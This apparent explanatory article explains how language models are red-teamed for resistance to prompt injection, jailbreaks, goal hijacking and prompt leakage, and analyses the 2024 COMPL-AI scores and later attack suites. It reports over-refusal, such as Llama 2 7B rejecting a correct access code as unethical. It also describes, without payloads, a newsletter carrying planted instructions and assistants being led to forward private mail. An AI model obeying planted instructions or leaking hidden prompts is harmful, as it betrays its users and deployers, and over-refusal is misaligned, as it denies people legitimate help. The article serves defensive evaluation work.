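# Cybersecurity resilience of general-purpose AI models: running attack tests, reporting the results and acting on low scores

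## What cybersecurity resilience means for a language model

The cybersecurity resilience of a language model is how well it keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to manipulate it. Testers measure it by red-teaming, which means attacking the model, with permission, to find out where it fails. They usually report a single number, such as the share of attacks the model resisted. That number can be misread because people use "cybersecurity" for several different properties of a model, and because testers sometimes attack a bare model and sometimes a product that contains one.

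A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task (summarising, translating, writing code, answering questions) without separate training for each. Its training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and in doing so acquires general abilities, including some its maker does not want used. Later training rewards the answers the maker prefers. The model learns most of its tendency to refuse certain requests at this stage, but the unwanted abilities are still present. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that attackers can work against this later training to get those abilities back.

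### Models, systems and who controls them

Most people use a language model as part of a larger application. A mail assistant, for example, combines a model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the application's designer, placed before the user's input), a connection to the mailbox, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps tools for sending and deleting mail. If the software feeds the result of each step back to the model so that it can choose the next one, people call the application an agent. The provider is the organisation that develops the model and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own product or work. The EU's AI Act defines both terms in law. The provider and deployer are often different companies, so a provider testing its model in the laboratory may not know what permissions a deployer will later give it.

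Those permissions can matter more than the model's own score. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, ranks "excessive agency" third on its current list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on large language models. The term means that the application lets a confused or manipulated model do real damage. Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software, gives an example from the list's explanation of the causes, in which an extension only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail. A successful attack on the same model produces a bad summary in a read-only assistant but outgoing mail in an assistant with that extension.

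In a closed release, the provider keeps the model's parameters, or weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers partly by what they control, which depends on the type of release. A customer of a closed model has "query access" and can usually only send inputs and read outputs. Someone with the weights has "model control" and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests. Some closed providers also let customers fine-tune a model remotely, which gives them a degree of model control. A closed provider can still watch the traffic, ban accounts and limit the settings that users may change, but these safeguards don't apply to a model that someone has downloaded.

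A resilience score for an open-weight model needs to be split by type of attack. A high score against users who try to talk the model out of its refusals is little evidence that it will resist a determined misuser, who can train the refusals away. A high score against instructions hidden in incoming mail keeps most of its value, because the sender doesn't control the copy of the model that reads the mail. The sender can still practise on another copy, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers with full access to an open-weight model can use it to develop attacks that also work on closed ones.

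### Four things "cybersecurity" can mean

A resilience score measures how well a model keeps doing what it should when an attacker tries to manipulate it with text, images or sound.

Protecting the weights and servers is closer to ordinary computer security, where the concern is that someone could steal the model or break into the machines that run it. The model's replies hardly matter here, except that they can reveal parts of the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe work in which researchers recovered some of the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial closed models just by sending carefully chosen queries. This is far less than stealing a whole model, but the information leaks through the same interface that customers use.

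Offensive ability is how well the model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in other people's systems. A separate property is the security of the code the model writes for programmers, who may paste a flaw into their product even when no attacker is involved in the conversation. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 list covers such insecure code under "improper output handling".

These are easy to confuse, and the worst mistake is to confuse resistance with offensive ability, because a high score is good on the first and can be alarming on the second. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on two tests. The first is an attack suite, a fixed collection of attack goals, methods and scoring rules that testers can run on many models, and the score means that nine in ten attacks failed. The second is a set of hacking exercises, and the score means that the model solved nine in ten. The second result might please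 a defender who wants to find holes in his own network, but it should worry anyone deciding whether to release the model to the public. The better a model is at breaking into systems, the more important it is that it refuses to do so for the wrong person, so a failure rate that was tolerable in a weak model may not be in a strong one.

The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile divides the subject differently, into three overlapping focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Resistance to manipulation and protection of the servers both seem to fall under securing AI systems. Offensive ability is relevant to the other two areas, as a tool for defenders and as a threat. A claim that a model "did well on cybersecurity" could concern any of these, so it makes sense to ask first what the testers attacked, or what they asked the model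 to attack.

### The attack families

For example, a user might ask a mail assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message is a newsletter from a stranger, who has included a note asking any AI that reads the mail to end its summary with a verse about ducks. The user never sees the note. The attack has worked if the summary includes the verse.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues mention demonstrations and scenarios in which a mail assistant forwards private messages to the attacker, or sends the malicious mail to all the user's contacts, so that the instructions spread like a computer worm. Respan describes a further problem for assistants that keep a memory between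 sessions. If a planted instruction gets into the memory, a single successful attack can taint every later session that reads from it.

The underlying weakness is that the system prompt, the user's request and the stranger's newsletter all reach the model in one stream, and nothing in the stream enforces which parts are orders and which are only material to read. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately. According to Respan, OWASP's view is that language models have no clean equivalent. Providers can train a model to give planted instructions less weight. This may make successful attacks much rarer, but it doesn't rule them out, so their success rate is a natural thing to measure.

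In direct prompt injection, the instructions come from the user. For example, the deployer's system prompt might limit the assistant to handling mail, and a user might get it to write a school essay anyway. If anyone is harmed, it is the deployer, who pays for the essay. Some writers use "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind, where the instructions are planted in material the model reads, and others use it for both. Readers therefore can't be sure what a test report means by the term unless it specifies "direct" or "indirect".

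A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its provider trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues give two broad explanations of why hand-written jailbreaks work. In "competing objectives", the attacker exploits the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions and its training to refuse. In "mismatched generalization", the attacker phrases a request in a form that the model understands but that its safety training never covered. If the second explanation is right, a more capable model could be harder to protect in one respect, because it understands more unusual forms of request and its safety training has to cover them too. Attackers can also automate the writing, either by searching mathematically for inputs that produce a compliant answer or by having one model write attacks on another while a judge scores the results. The judge is the person,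 rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success.

Two further terms, goal hijacking and prompt leakage, describe what the attacker achieves. Goal hijacking is making the model do another task instead of, or in addition to, the one it had. The duck verse is a minor example. Prompt leakage is making the model reveal hidden instructions, such as the deployer's system prompt. Both can happen directly or indirectly. For example, a user can ask the mail assistant for its system prompt, or a stranger's message can tell the assistant to include that prompt in its reply. If a table of results lists "40% prompt injection" and "40% goal hijacking", a single attack can count under both, because prompt injection is the method and goal hijacking is the outcome.

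### Where NIST and OWASP agree

The current NIST taxonomy dates from March 2025 and the current OWASP list from August 2026. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal and means, while OWASP ranks risks for people who build applications. The two still match fairly well on the attack families, and OWASP (2026) has expanded the mappings between its list and NIST's work.

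| Attack family | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP, 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An attack by the user to get round restrictions on output | A kind of direct prompt injection (entry 1) |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's instructions work against more trusted ones, such as the system prompt | The user, or someone with the user's access, supplies the input (entry 1) |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party controls something the model reads | The model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw (entry 1) |
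| Goal hijacking | No entry under this name; "hijacking" an agent is a violation of integrity | Falls within the broad definition of prompt injection (entry 1) |
| Prompt leakage | "Prompt extraction", a compromise of privacy | "Hidden context exposure" (entry 8) |

OWASP's separate list for agents does include goal hijacking as its own entry. The copy on the aggregator site Ecosyste.ms lists it first, as "Agent Goal Hijack".

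The definitions differ slightly, but enough to change a count of prompt injections. OWASP treats every jailbreak as a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues say direct prompt injection must override a more trusted instruction, so a jailbreak of a model with no system prompt would not count. OWASP's definition also doesn't require an attacker. It covers any input, including a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Resilience concerns only deliberate manipulation, so it is narrower in scope than OWASP's prompt injection entry.

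Sources also differ on how seriously to take prompt leakage. Vassilev and colleagues observe that system prompts can be commercial secrets, and report that researchers used a small set of fixed queries to extract more than 60% of prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. According to Respan, OWASP's position is that nobody should treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security, and that a leak matters when it reveals something that helps an attacker. A leak can help, since attackers increasingly map an application's tools and the limits of its safeguards before they attack, as Meiri (2026) observes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for the security company Akamai. Still, testers would record a leaked prompt that contains only a request for politeness as a successful attack, though it would do little harm in practice.

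Most of the risks on OWASP's list fall outside resilience. A resilience score is directly relevant to prompt injection and hidden context exposure, and partly relevant to the disclosure of sensitive information. It can't replace a review of the other risks. According to SC Media, these include supply chain risks, poisoned data and models, runaway consumption of computing power, and misinformation.

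Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, but it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. According to Respan, OWASP's team classified 6,639 recorded incidents and gave them a quarter of the weight in the ranking, while a vote of practitioners got the other three quarters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach the public databases. This is plausible, but the low count could also mean that practitioners overrate the risk, and it is hard to tell which from an incident database. A deliberate test can at least show whether a model has the weakness.

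### From attacks to a number

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and the resilience score is the share that fail. If 30 of 200 attacks succeed, the attack success rate is 30 ÷ 200 = 0.15, and the resilience score is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

A model is more resilient when its attack success rate is lower or its score is higher. A European test published in 2024 used a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher was better, while many other testers publish the success rate as a percentage, so readers need to know whether higher is better to interpret "15%" or "0.85". Depending on the tester, the 200 may be attempts or attack goals, such as "get the assistant to forward a message", and a goal may take several attempts. The glossary of the NIST taxonomy defines red teaming but has no entry for attack success rate, so each tester has to state what it counts.

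A rate of 0.15 doesn't mean that 15% of real attacks will succeed, because real attackers don't draw at random from a tester's collection. Someone who finds one of the 30 attacks that work can keep using it and ignore the other 170. The rate also gives every success equal weight, so the example with the ducks counts as much as the one with the forwarded mail. And it covers only the attacks that the testers thought of and had time to try. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do, and that results can change as new attacks appear.

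A high score can also mislead, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect 1.0 against jailbreaks and be useless. The attack success rate does not measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Testers have to measure it separately, with ordinary requests that the model ought to answer.

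## How to read one low score: the 2024 European test

In October 2024 Reuters reported that some prominent language models were falling short of European rules in areas such as "cybersecurity resilience". The story, which Insurance Journal reprinted, gave two scores for "prompt hijacking" on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.38. Providers have long since replaced both models, so the scores are no help in choosing a model today. They are still a good worked example because the tests are public and a reader can trace each score to the attacks.

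The figures come from COMPL-AI, a suite of tests released that month by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss startup LatticeFlow AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) explain how they translated the EU's AI Act into technical requirements and looked for existing tests to measure each one. They derive one requirement, "Cyberattack Resilience", from the Act's articles on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and measure it with two tests, TensorTrust and LLM RuLES.

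The "prompt hijacking" scores in the press are the TensorTrust results alone. In the paper, Llama 2 13B scored 0.418 and Mixtral scored 0.375. These scores are the share of attacks that failed, so about 58% of the attacks worked on Llama 2 13B and 62.5% on Mixtral.

Guldimann and colleagues count an attack as successful if it either hijacks the model's goal or makes the model leak its secret, so a reader can't tell from the 0.42 score which happened more often. Reuters described only part of what the test counts when it defined prompt hijacking as disguising a malicious prompt as a legitimate one to extract sensitive information.

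### TensorTrust

TensorTrust began as an online game set in a pretend bank, where a language model guards each player's account (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023, *Tensor Trust*). The defending player writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction, which together should make the model reply "access granted" to anyone who enters the code and nobody else. The attacker sees none of this, and writes a message that the game inserts between the opening and closing instructions. Attackers can win by getting the model to grant access without the code (hijacking), or by getting it to reveal the code and then entering it (extraction, a form of prompt leakage).

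This is much simpler than a real application, but it makes scoring easy. A program only has to look for two words or a password, so nobody has to decide whether a reply is harmful.

Players submitted 126,808 attacks, many of which were duplicates or didn't work. To build a benchmark, Toyer and colleagues paired attacks with defences at random and kept only the pairs in which the attack beat at least two of three reference models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2). After some manual checks, 775 hijacking cases and 569 extraction cases remained. Because this filter removed the weak attacks, a score of 0.4 on the benchmark doesn't mean that 60% of everything the players tried would work.

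It seems likely that Guldimann and colleagues used the filtered cases, but this isn't certain because they don't give the number of attacks they ran. They refer to TensorTrust's benchmark, and their scores for all three sizes of Llama 2 fall between the hijacking and extraction scores that Toyer and colleagues got with the filtered cases. For the 13B model, Toyer and colleagues found that 49.4% of hijacking attacks and 30.0% of extraction attacks failed, and the COMPL-AI figure is 41.8%.

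The choice of attacks also works in the models' favour. The game ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so players wrote their attacks to beat that model, and some attacks relied on its quirks, such as rare strings that it can't repeat. COMPL-AI reuses the players' attacks as fixed attacks, which are written in advance and run unchanged on every model. Someone who had practised on Llama 2 or Mixtral would probably have found attacks that worked better on those models.

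The access code can also be used to catch models that refuse everything. Toyer and colleagues gave each model the correct code and reported how often it granted access, which they call "defense validity". Llama 2 7B Chat resisted 66.1% of hijacking attacks, more than either of the larger Llama 2 Chat models, but it accepted the correct code only 19.1% of the time. It once rejected a correct code because, it said, denying people access over a password would be unethical. GPT-4 resisted 84.3% of hijacking attacks and accepted the correct code 81.7% of the time, so its resistance did not come from refusing everyone.

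Guldimann and colleagues report only the share of attacks that failed. They don't mention testing whether the model grants access when given the correct code. A model could therefore get a good TensorTrust score in COMPL-AI by refusing access to everyone.

### LLM RuLES

Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, wrote 14 short scenarios in which a model has to obey rules while it talks to a user. In one, the model must not repeat a secret key. Others resemble children's games. Nine "harmless" rules cover what the model must not do, and ten "helpful" rules cover what it must do, such as giving a set reply when the user supplies the right password. A few lines of code check each response for violations.

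The test cases fall into three sets. In the 475 "Benign" cases, the conversation has nothing to do with breaking a rule. In the 475 "Basic" cases, the user simply asks the model to break one. In the 745 "Redteam" cases, the user tries a trick, such as announcing that the rule has changed, offering a misleading interpretation of it, or disguising the request. Mu and colleagues chose fairly simple tricks because many models already struggled with them.

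COMPL-AI's score is the percentage of test cases the model passes across all scenarios. Guldimann and colleagues don't specify which of the three sets they used. If they used all of them, 28% of the cases behind this part of the "cyberattack" score contain no attack, and a model could lose marks just for following instructions poorly. This is only partly a flaw, because 890 of the 1,695 cases concern helpful rules, and a model that refuses everything will fail those.

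Both tests use direct prompt injection. Neither covers the indirect kind, such as the newsletter with a hidden note for the mail assistant, and they reveal little about jailbreaks. Guldimann et al. describe the category as covering both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but Toyer et al. and Mu et al. distinguish their work from tests of trained refusals.

### What gets lost in the average

The category score is the plain average of the two tests:

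- Mixtral 8x7B: (0.375 + 0.26) ÷ 2 = 0.32
- Llama 2 13B: (0.418 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 0.39

Here are the results for all twelve models, with their scores for harmful content, a separate requirement in the suite.

| Model | TensorTrust | LLM RuLES | Cyberattack resilience | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.657 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not run | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
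| Llama 3 70B | 0.568 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Yi 34B | 0.539 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.548 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.454 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.428 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.418 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.375 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.312 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

INSAIT (2024) said in its launch statement that many models scored "only around 50%" on cybersecurity and fairness. The twelve cybersecurity scores average about 0.5, but they range from 0.27 to 0.80 and only a few are close to that average. The paper's text wrongly calls Mixtral the third-worst model on cyberattack resilience, when only Mistral 7B scored lower.

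Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B have the same category score, 0.39, but the 7B model did much better on TensorTrust (0.514 against 0.418) and worse on LLM RuLES (0.27 against 0.36). Its habit of refusing everything would explain much of this difference, though probably not all of it, since refusing raises its score against TensorTrust's attacks and lowers it on the helpful rules. When Mu and colleagues tried plain requests to break rules, Llama 2 7B Chat passed only 14.7% of the cases for helpful rules, as expected from a model that refuses too much, but it also passed only 38.5% of those for harmless rules. A provider with this result would want to find out whether the model could follow the instructions at all before trying to make it more resistant to attack.

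GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks third with 0.66, but that score is based on LLM RuLES alone, so it isn't comparable with the others in the column. Guldimann and colleagues mark the TensorTrust result as missing and explain that they couldn't run some tests, for instance because of limits in a provider's interface. In the original TensorTrust study, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 18.4% of hijacking attacks and 12.3% of extraction attacks. If COMPL-AI had used the average of those two figures, the category score would have been about 0.41 and the model would have ranked around seventh. That comparison would also have been unfair, because the benchmark's attacks were selected because they succeeded against reference models that included GPT-3.5 Turbo.

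The top two models in the table, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, have close averages of 0.80 and 0.77. But Claude leads by 0.18 on TensorTrust, and GPT-4 Turbo leads by 0.12 on LLM RuLES. A deployer choosing between them in 2024 would have learned more from the test closer to the planned application than from the average.

Guldimann and colleagues use plain averages throughout because, as they read it, the Act never ranks one requirement above another. Averaging is a reasonable way to summarise a law, but it is less suited to security because an attacker can choose whichever method works, even if the model resists others well.

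### High marks for harmful content

All twelve models did well on harmful content, scoring at least 0.96, including those that failed to resist most of the TensorTrust attacks. Mistral 7B scored 0.98, even though it ranked last on cyberattack resilience.

The scores differ partly because the tests measure different things. For harmful content, Guldimann and colleagues gave the models unfinished texts to complete and toxic requests to answer, then ran the replies through a program that detects toxic language. They credit the high scores to the training that follows pre-training. In TensorTrust, the attacker tries to make the model say "access granted". Those words are harmless, so the model can't recognise the attack from the content of the answer and has to keep track of whose instructions to follow.

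Some evidence also suggests that training for harmlessness doesn't help with this, or at least didn't at the time. Mu and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which Meta and Google had trained to behave responsibly, were significantly worse at following rules than the original versions. They concluded that many existing methods, particularly those aimed at avoiding harmful output, weren't enough to make a model obey an application's rules. A provider with good results for harmful content therefore had little reason to expect good results for hijacking.

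### The overall scores that didn't match

Reuters also quoted overall averages. Claude 3 Opus had the highest at 0.89, and models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged 0.75 or more. These figures don't match the paper, in which Guldimann and colleagues calculate an overall score in two ways. When they average over the Act's ethical principles, GPT-4 Turbo scores highest at 0.84, Claude 3 Opus scores 0.82, and the lowest score is 0.72. When they average over the technical requirements, the corresponding figures are 0.81, 0.79 and 0.67. An article on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, pointed out the mismatch and also gave GPT-4 Turbo 0.89.

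The likeliest explanation is a single requirement called "Traceability". It concerns watermarks, hidden marks that let software recognise text as the work of a model. Every model scored 0, because no provider offered a watermark that the testers could check. Without this requirement, Claude's score for transparency rises from 0.64 to 0.955, and its average over the five principles becomes:

(0.81 + 1.00 + 0.955 + 0.68 + 0.99) ÷ 5 = 0.89

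The same calculation gives 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.76 for the lowest-scoring of the twelve models, which fits what Reuters reported. If this is right, the press figures left out a test that every model had failed, and nobody made an arithmetical error.

None of these overall scores is much use for judging resilience. In the average over principles, TensorTrust counts for half of cyberattack resilience, which counts for half of "technical robustness and safety", one of five principles, so TensorTrust makes up one twentieth of the total. If Mixtral had resisted every TensorTrust attack, its overall score would have risen only from 0.74 to 0.77.

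### An audit or a roadmap?

Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force. They set no pass mark because, until official standards exist, they can't use a score to determine whether a model complies. Reuters mentioned the Act's fines in the same story as the scores, but nothing in the test links a 0.42 to a fine. The researchers also tested each model alone, without the filters, permissions and monitoring a deployer might add, and covered many requirements with a few tests each rather than any one requirement in depth.

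They add that their main aim was to let providers assess their own models, not to present a public leaderboard. LatticeFlow did publish a leaderboard on the day of the Reuters story.

Petar Tsankov, LatticeFlow's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, was more positive, telling Reuters that the results were good overall and gave companies a roadmap for adjusting their models to the Act. The European Commission, which can't verify outside tools, welcomed the work as a "first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements.

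Tsankov has a point, because the contrast between harmful content and hijacking did show where providers had and hadn't put in effort. Because the suite is open source, a provider can also run it and look at the individual attacks that succeeded, which are a better guide to repairs than the score. But providers may try to improve the score rather than the model's security. A provider could raise its TensorTrust result by training on the published attacks, or by making the model refuse more, as Llama 2 7B did, and neither would make the model much safer in a real product.

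After testing models alone, LatticeFlow AI has since used hijacking attacks from TensorTrust to assess guardrails, which are filters that should block dangerous inputs to a model. Its methodology runs the attacks through a filter and counts how many are blocked. It also runs ordinary conversations through the filter to measure how much it interferes with harmless use, a check that the 2024 TensorTrust score did not include.

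### The DeepSeek models

The suite made the news again a few months later, when LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) reported on two small models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Both were distilled, meaning that DeepSeek had trained an existing small model to imitate its large one, R1. One started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the other from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B.

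The two models had the lowest cybersecurity scores on the leaderboard. ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?* reported that the Llama-based model scored 0.15 on hijacking and prompt leakage, which means about 85% of the attacks worked. Llama 2 70B scored 0.43 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.84. The article's headline referred to DeepSeek R1, but LatticeFlow did not test the large R1 model. It tested small imitations, which can be much easier to manipulate than the original.

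The most useful part of this test is LatticeFlow's finding that both of DeepSeek's distilled models were more vulnerable to goal hijacking and prompt leakage than the base models they were built from. A low leaderboard rank can have many causes, including model size, but each distilled model was the same size as its base model, which points to the further training as the cause. This suggests that anyone who adapts an open-weight model should test it again instead of relying on the original provider's score. INSAIT similarly said that bias had worsened during the modification.

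Models in the R1 family write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, which may have lowered the score. Toyer and colleagues found that wordy models tend to leak parts of their prompt by accident. A scoring program that searched the reasoning as well as the answer could find a password that the user would never see. LatticeFlow didn't explain in its announcement how it treated the reasoning, so it's hard to tell how much this contributed to the drop, if at all.

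Both distilled models scored well on toxicity and outperformed their base models. DeepSeek's further training therefore coincided with better toxicity scores but lower cybersecurity resilience.

### The suite since then

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have revised their *COMPL-AI* test suite, but they don't seem to have published new results for current models. In March 2026, the project page described the update as still in progress. They had rebuilt the software on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running tests, and were replacing tests that had become too easy for leading models or that models might have seen in training. The suite still had two tests for cyberattack resilience, LLM RuLES and "instruction_goal_hijacking". The page no longer listed TensorTrust, though the new test may use some of the same attacks.

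They also warn that scores from the old and new versions aren't directly comparable, even where a test has kept its name. If a current model scored 0.8 on the new version, that wouldn't show it was more than twice as resilient as Mixtral, which scored 0.32 on the old one.

The file history of the public leaderboard, LatticeFlow AI's *compl-ai-board*, showed no new results for about nine months as of September 2025. Similar tools built by other researchers don't provide the missing scores either. *VERA* (2026), a dashboard for assessing models in light of the AI Act, includes a cyber resilience score, but its published runs cover four small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, among them Mistral 7B. A provider who wants a COMPL-AI score for a current model will probably have to run the suite, and will need to run it on an older model too for comparison.

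## How to run an attack suite on commercial and open-weight models

Before sending the first prompt, testers make most of the choices that determine a resilience score. They decide what kind of attacker to simulate, which version of the model to test, where to get the attacks and how many times to try each one. Two careful testers can choose differently and get very different scores for the same model.

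### Writing the threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can spend. For the mail assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who wants it to forward private messages. He can send the user up to ten mails and practise on his own account, but he can't see the user's mailbox or the system prompt.

The test has to deliver its attacks by email, because the stranger never talks to the assistant, and it makes ten attempts at each goal. Attacks written for other models aren't enough, because the stranger can practise.

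Published tests assume quite different attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) assumes a user who sends one message to a chat model and doesn't adapt it to the reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which the attacker controls part of something an agent reads, such as an email or a code file. The attacker also sees the whole conversation in advance and knows exactly which action to trigger, which a real stranger would have to find out.

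For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given the attackers' level of access, but a skilled attacker with the same access could do much better, because the rates average over everyone's failed attempts, including those of beginners.

### Fixing the target

The tester should record the model's exact identifier, the date, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the tools and their permissions, and which filters are on. Even details that look minor can change the result. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with its reasoning switched on and 35% with it off. In the competition, they switched reasoning off for most models but left it on for three, so the comparison between models isn't quite even.

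*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI. The tests mostly used high reasoning levels because these generally make a model harder to jailbreak. The provider therefore can't blame a successful attack on an unusually weak setting. But a deployer who picks a lower reasoning level to save money may get less resilience than the score suggests.

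A provider can test its own model with and without filters. The run without filters shows what the model's training achieves alone, and the run with them is closer to what customers get. Outside testers can usually run only the version with filters.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Customers' software reaches a commercial model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving replies, so an attack suite run through the API tests everything behind it. Timm and colleagues note that companies hosting their own models usually add defences beyond the model's training. An outside tester who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter. The difference hardly matters to a deployer, who buys both together, but a provider needs to know which part to repair.

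The provider may also update the model or a filter during the test without changing the model's name or telling anyone. The tester can limit the problem by choosing a dated version if there is one, finishing quickly, and repeating a sample of the prompts at the end. If the sample's results differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the earlier and later parts of the test may have measured different systems. Timm and colleagues confined their testing to two separate weeks and published which models they tested in each.

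Downloaded weights stay the same, so a tester can repeat the test a year later. They come without the provider's hosted filters, and the tester has to choose the system prompt and settings. The tester also controls who sees the prompts, which is one reason Maple and colleagues left closed models out of their latest release. Another is that a company's terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing, so anyone testing another company's hosted model should check the terms and get permission.

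Many testers rent access to open-weight models from a hosting company instead of running the weights themselves, which brings back some of the uncertainty of testing commercial models. Maple and colleagues selected ten models but lost two when the host, Together AI, changed its service. One of the remaining eight was a compressed version of the published model, which may not behave exactly like the original.

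A ranking that places commercial APIs next to bare open-weight models compares protected systems with unprotected ones. The comparison is useful to a deployer who would use the open-weight model without adding safeguards, but it is weak evidence about whose training worked better. Prompt-based tests also don't cover retraining the model or interfering directly with how it generates its answers, so attacks that require the weights need separate tests.

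### Choosing the attacks

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Cheap, and easy to repeat on many models | Providers may already have trained against it |
| Automated attacker | Adapts to the target without much human labour | Costly per goal, and the result depends on the attacker's quality and budget |
| Human competition | Finds new attacks, including ones nobody thought to automate | Effort is uneven and hard to repeat |

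Two well-known fixed sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, date from 2024. Maple and colleagues describe HarmBench as a framework for comparing automated attack methods and models' refusals, with specialised classifiers to judge the replies. JailbreakBench combines a fixed set of harmful behaviours with standard threat models and a public collection of attacks, so that researchers can reproduce each other's results.

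AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, is the closest of the three to the mail assistant because it tests indirect prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each test, the agent gets a legitimate task and, while working on it, reads data in which an attacker has hidden a malicious task.

Testers still use these sets. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran 200 HarmBench prompts on 35 open models. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, lists HarmBench among the widely used benchmarks. The goals in these sets probably stay useful longer than the attacks. A request for help with a crime is as good a test as it was in 2024, but providers have had two years to train against the attacks that worked then. A tester can therefore keep the old goals and replace the attacks.

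Garak and PyRIT are two common programs for running attack tests. Garak, a scanner that first appeared in 2023 and is now maintained by NVIDIA, sends a library of ready-made attacks to a model and checks the replies with automatic detectors. PyRIT, a toolkit Microsoft released in 2024, has components for connecting to a target, rewriting prompts, holding longer conversations and scoring the results. A scanner is convenient for a first look, while a toolkit takes more work but can be adapted to the threat model.

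Fixed attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, practicing on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and testing on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

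The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which the team had not designed them for. The model is old, so the 81% figure no longer matters much, but anyone who relied on the 11% figure would have badly misjudged how the agent would perform against attackers who had studied it.

It also matters who selects the fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques that can be combined in over 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer, without revising any of them in response to the models' replies. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. On the two current models where they found any universal jailbreaks, the expert's 500 combinations included more of them than the random 1,000, about 6 times as many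 on one model and about 13 times as many on the other.

Automated attackers, often a second language model, revise their prompts after each reply. Timm and colleagues observe that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. They left such methods out because running an automated search for every goal and technique would be prohibitively expensive. A provider whose model resists all the fixed attacks could therefore spend its remaining budget on automated attacks for a few of the most serious goals.

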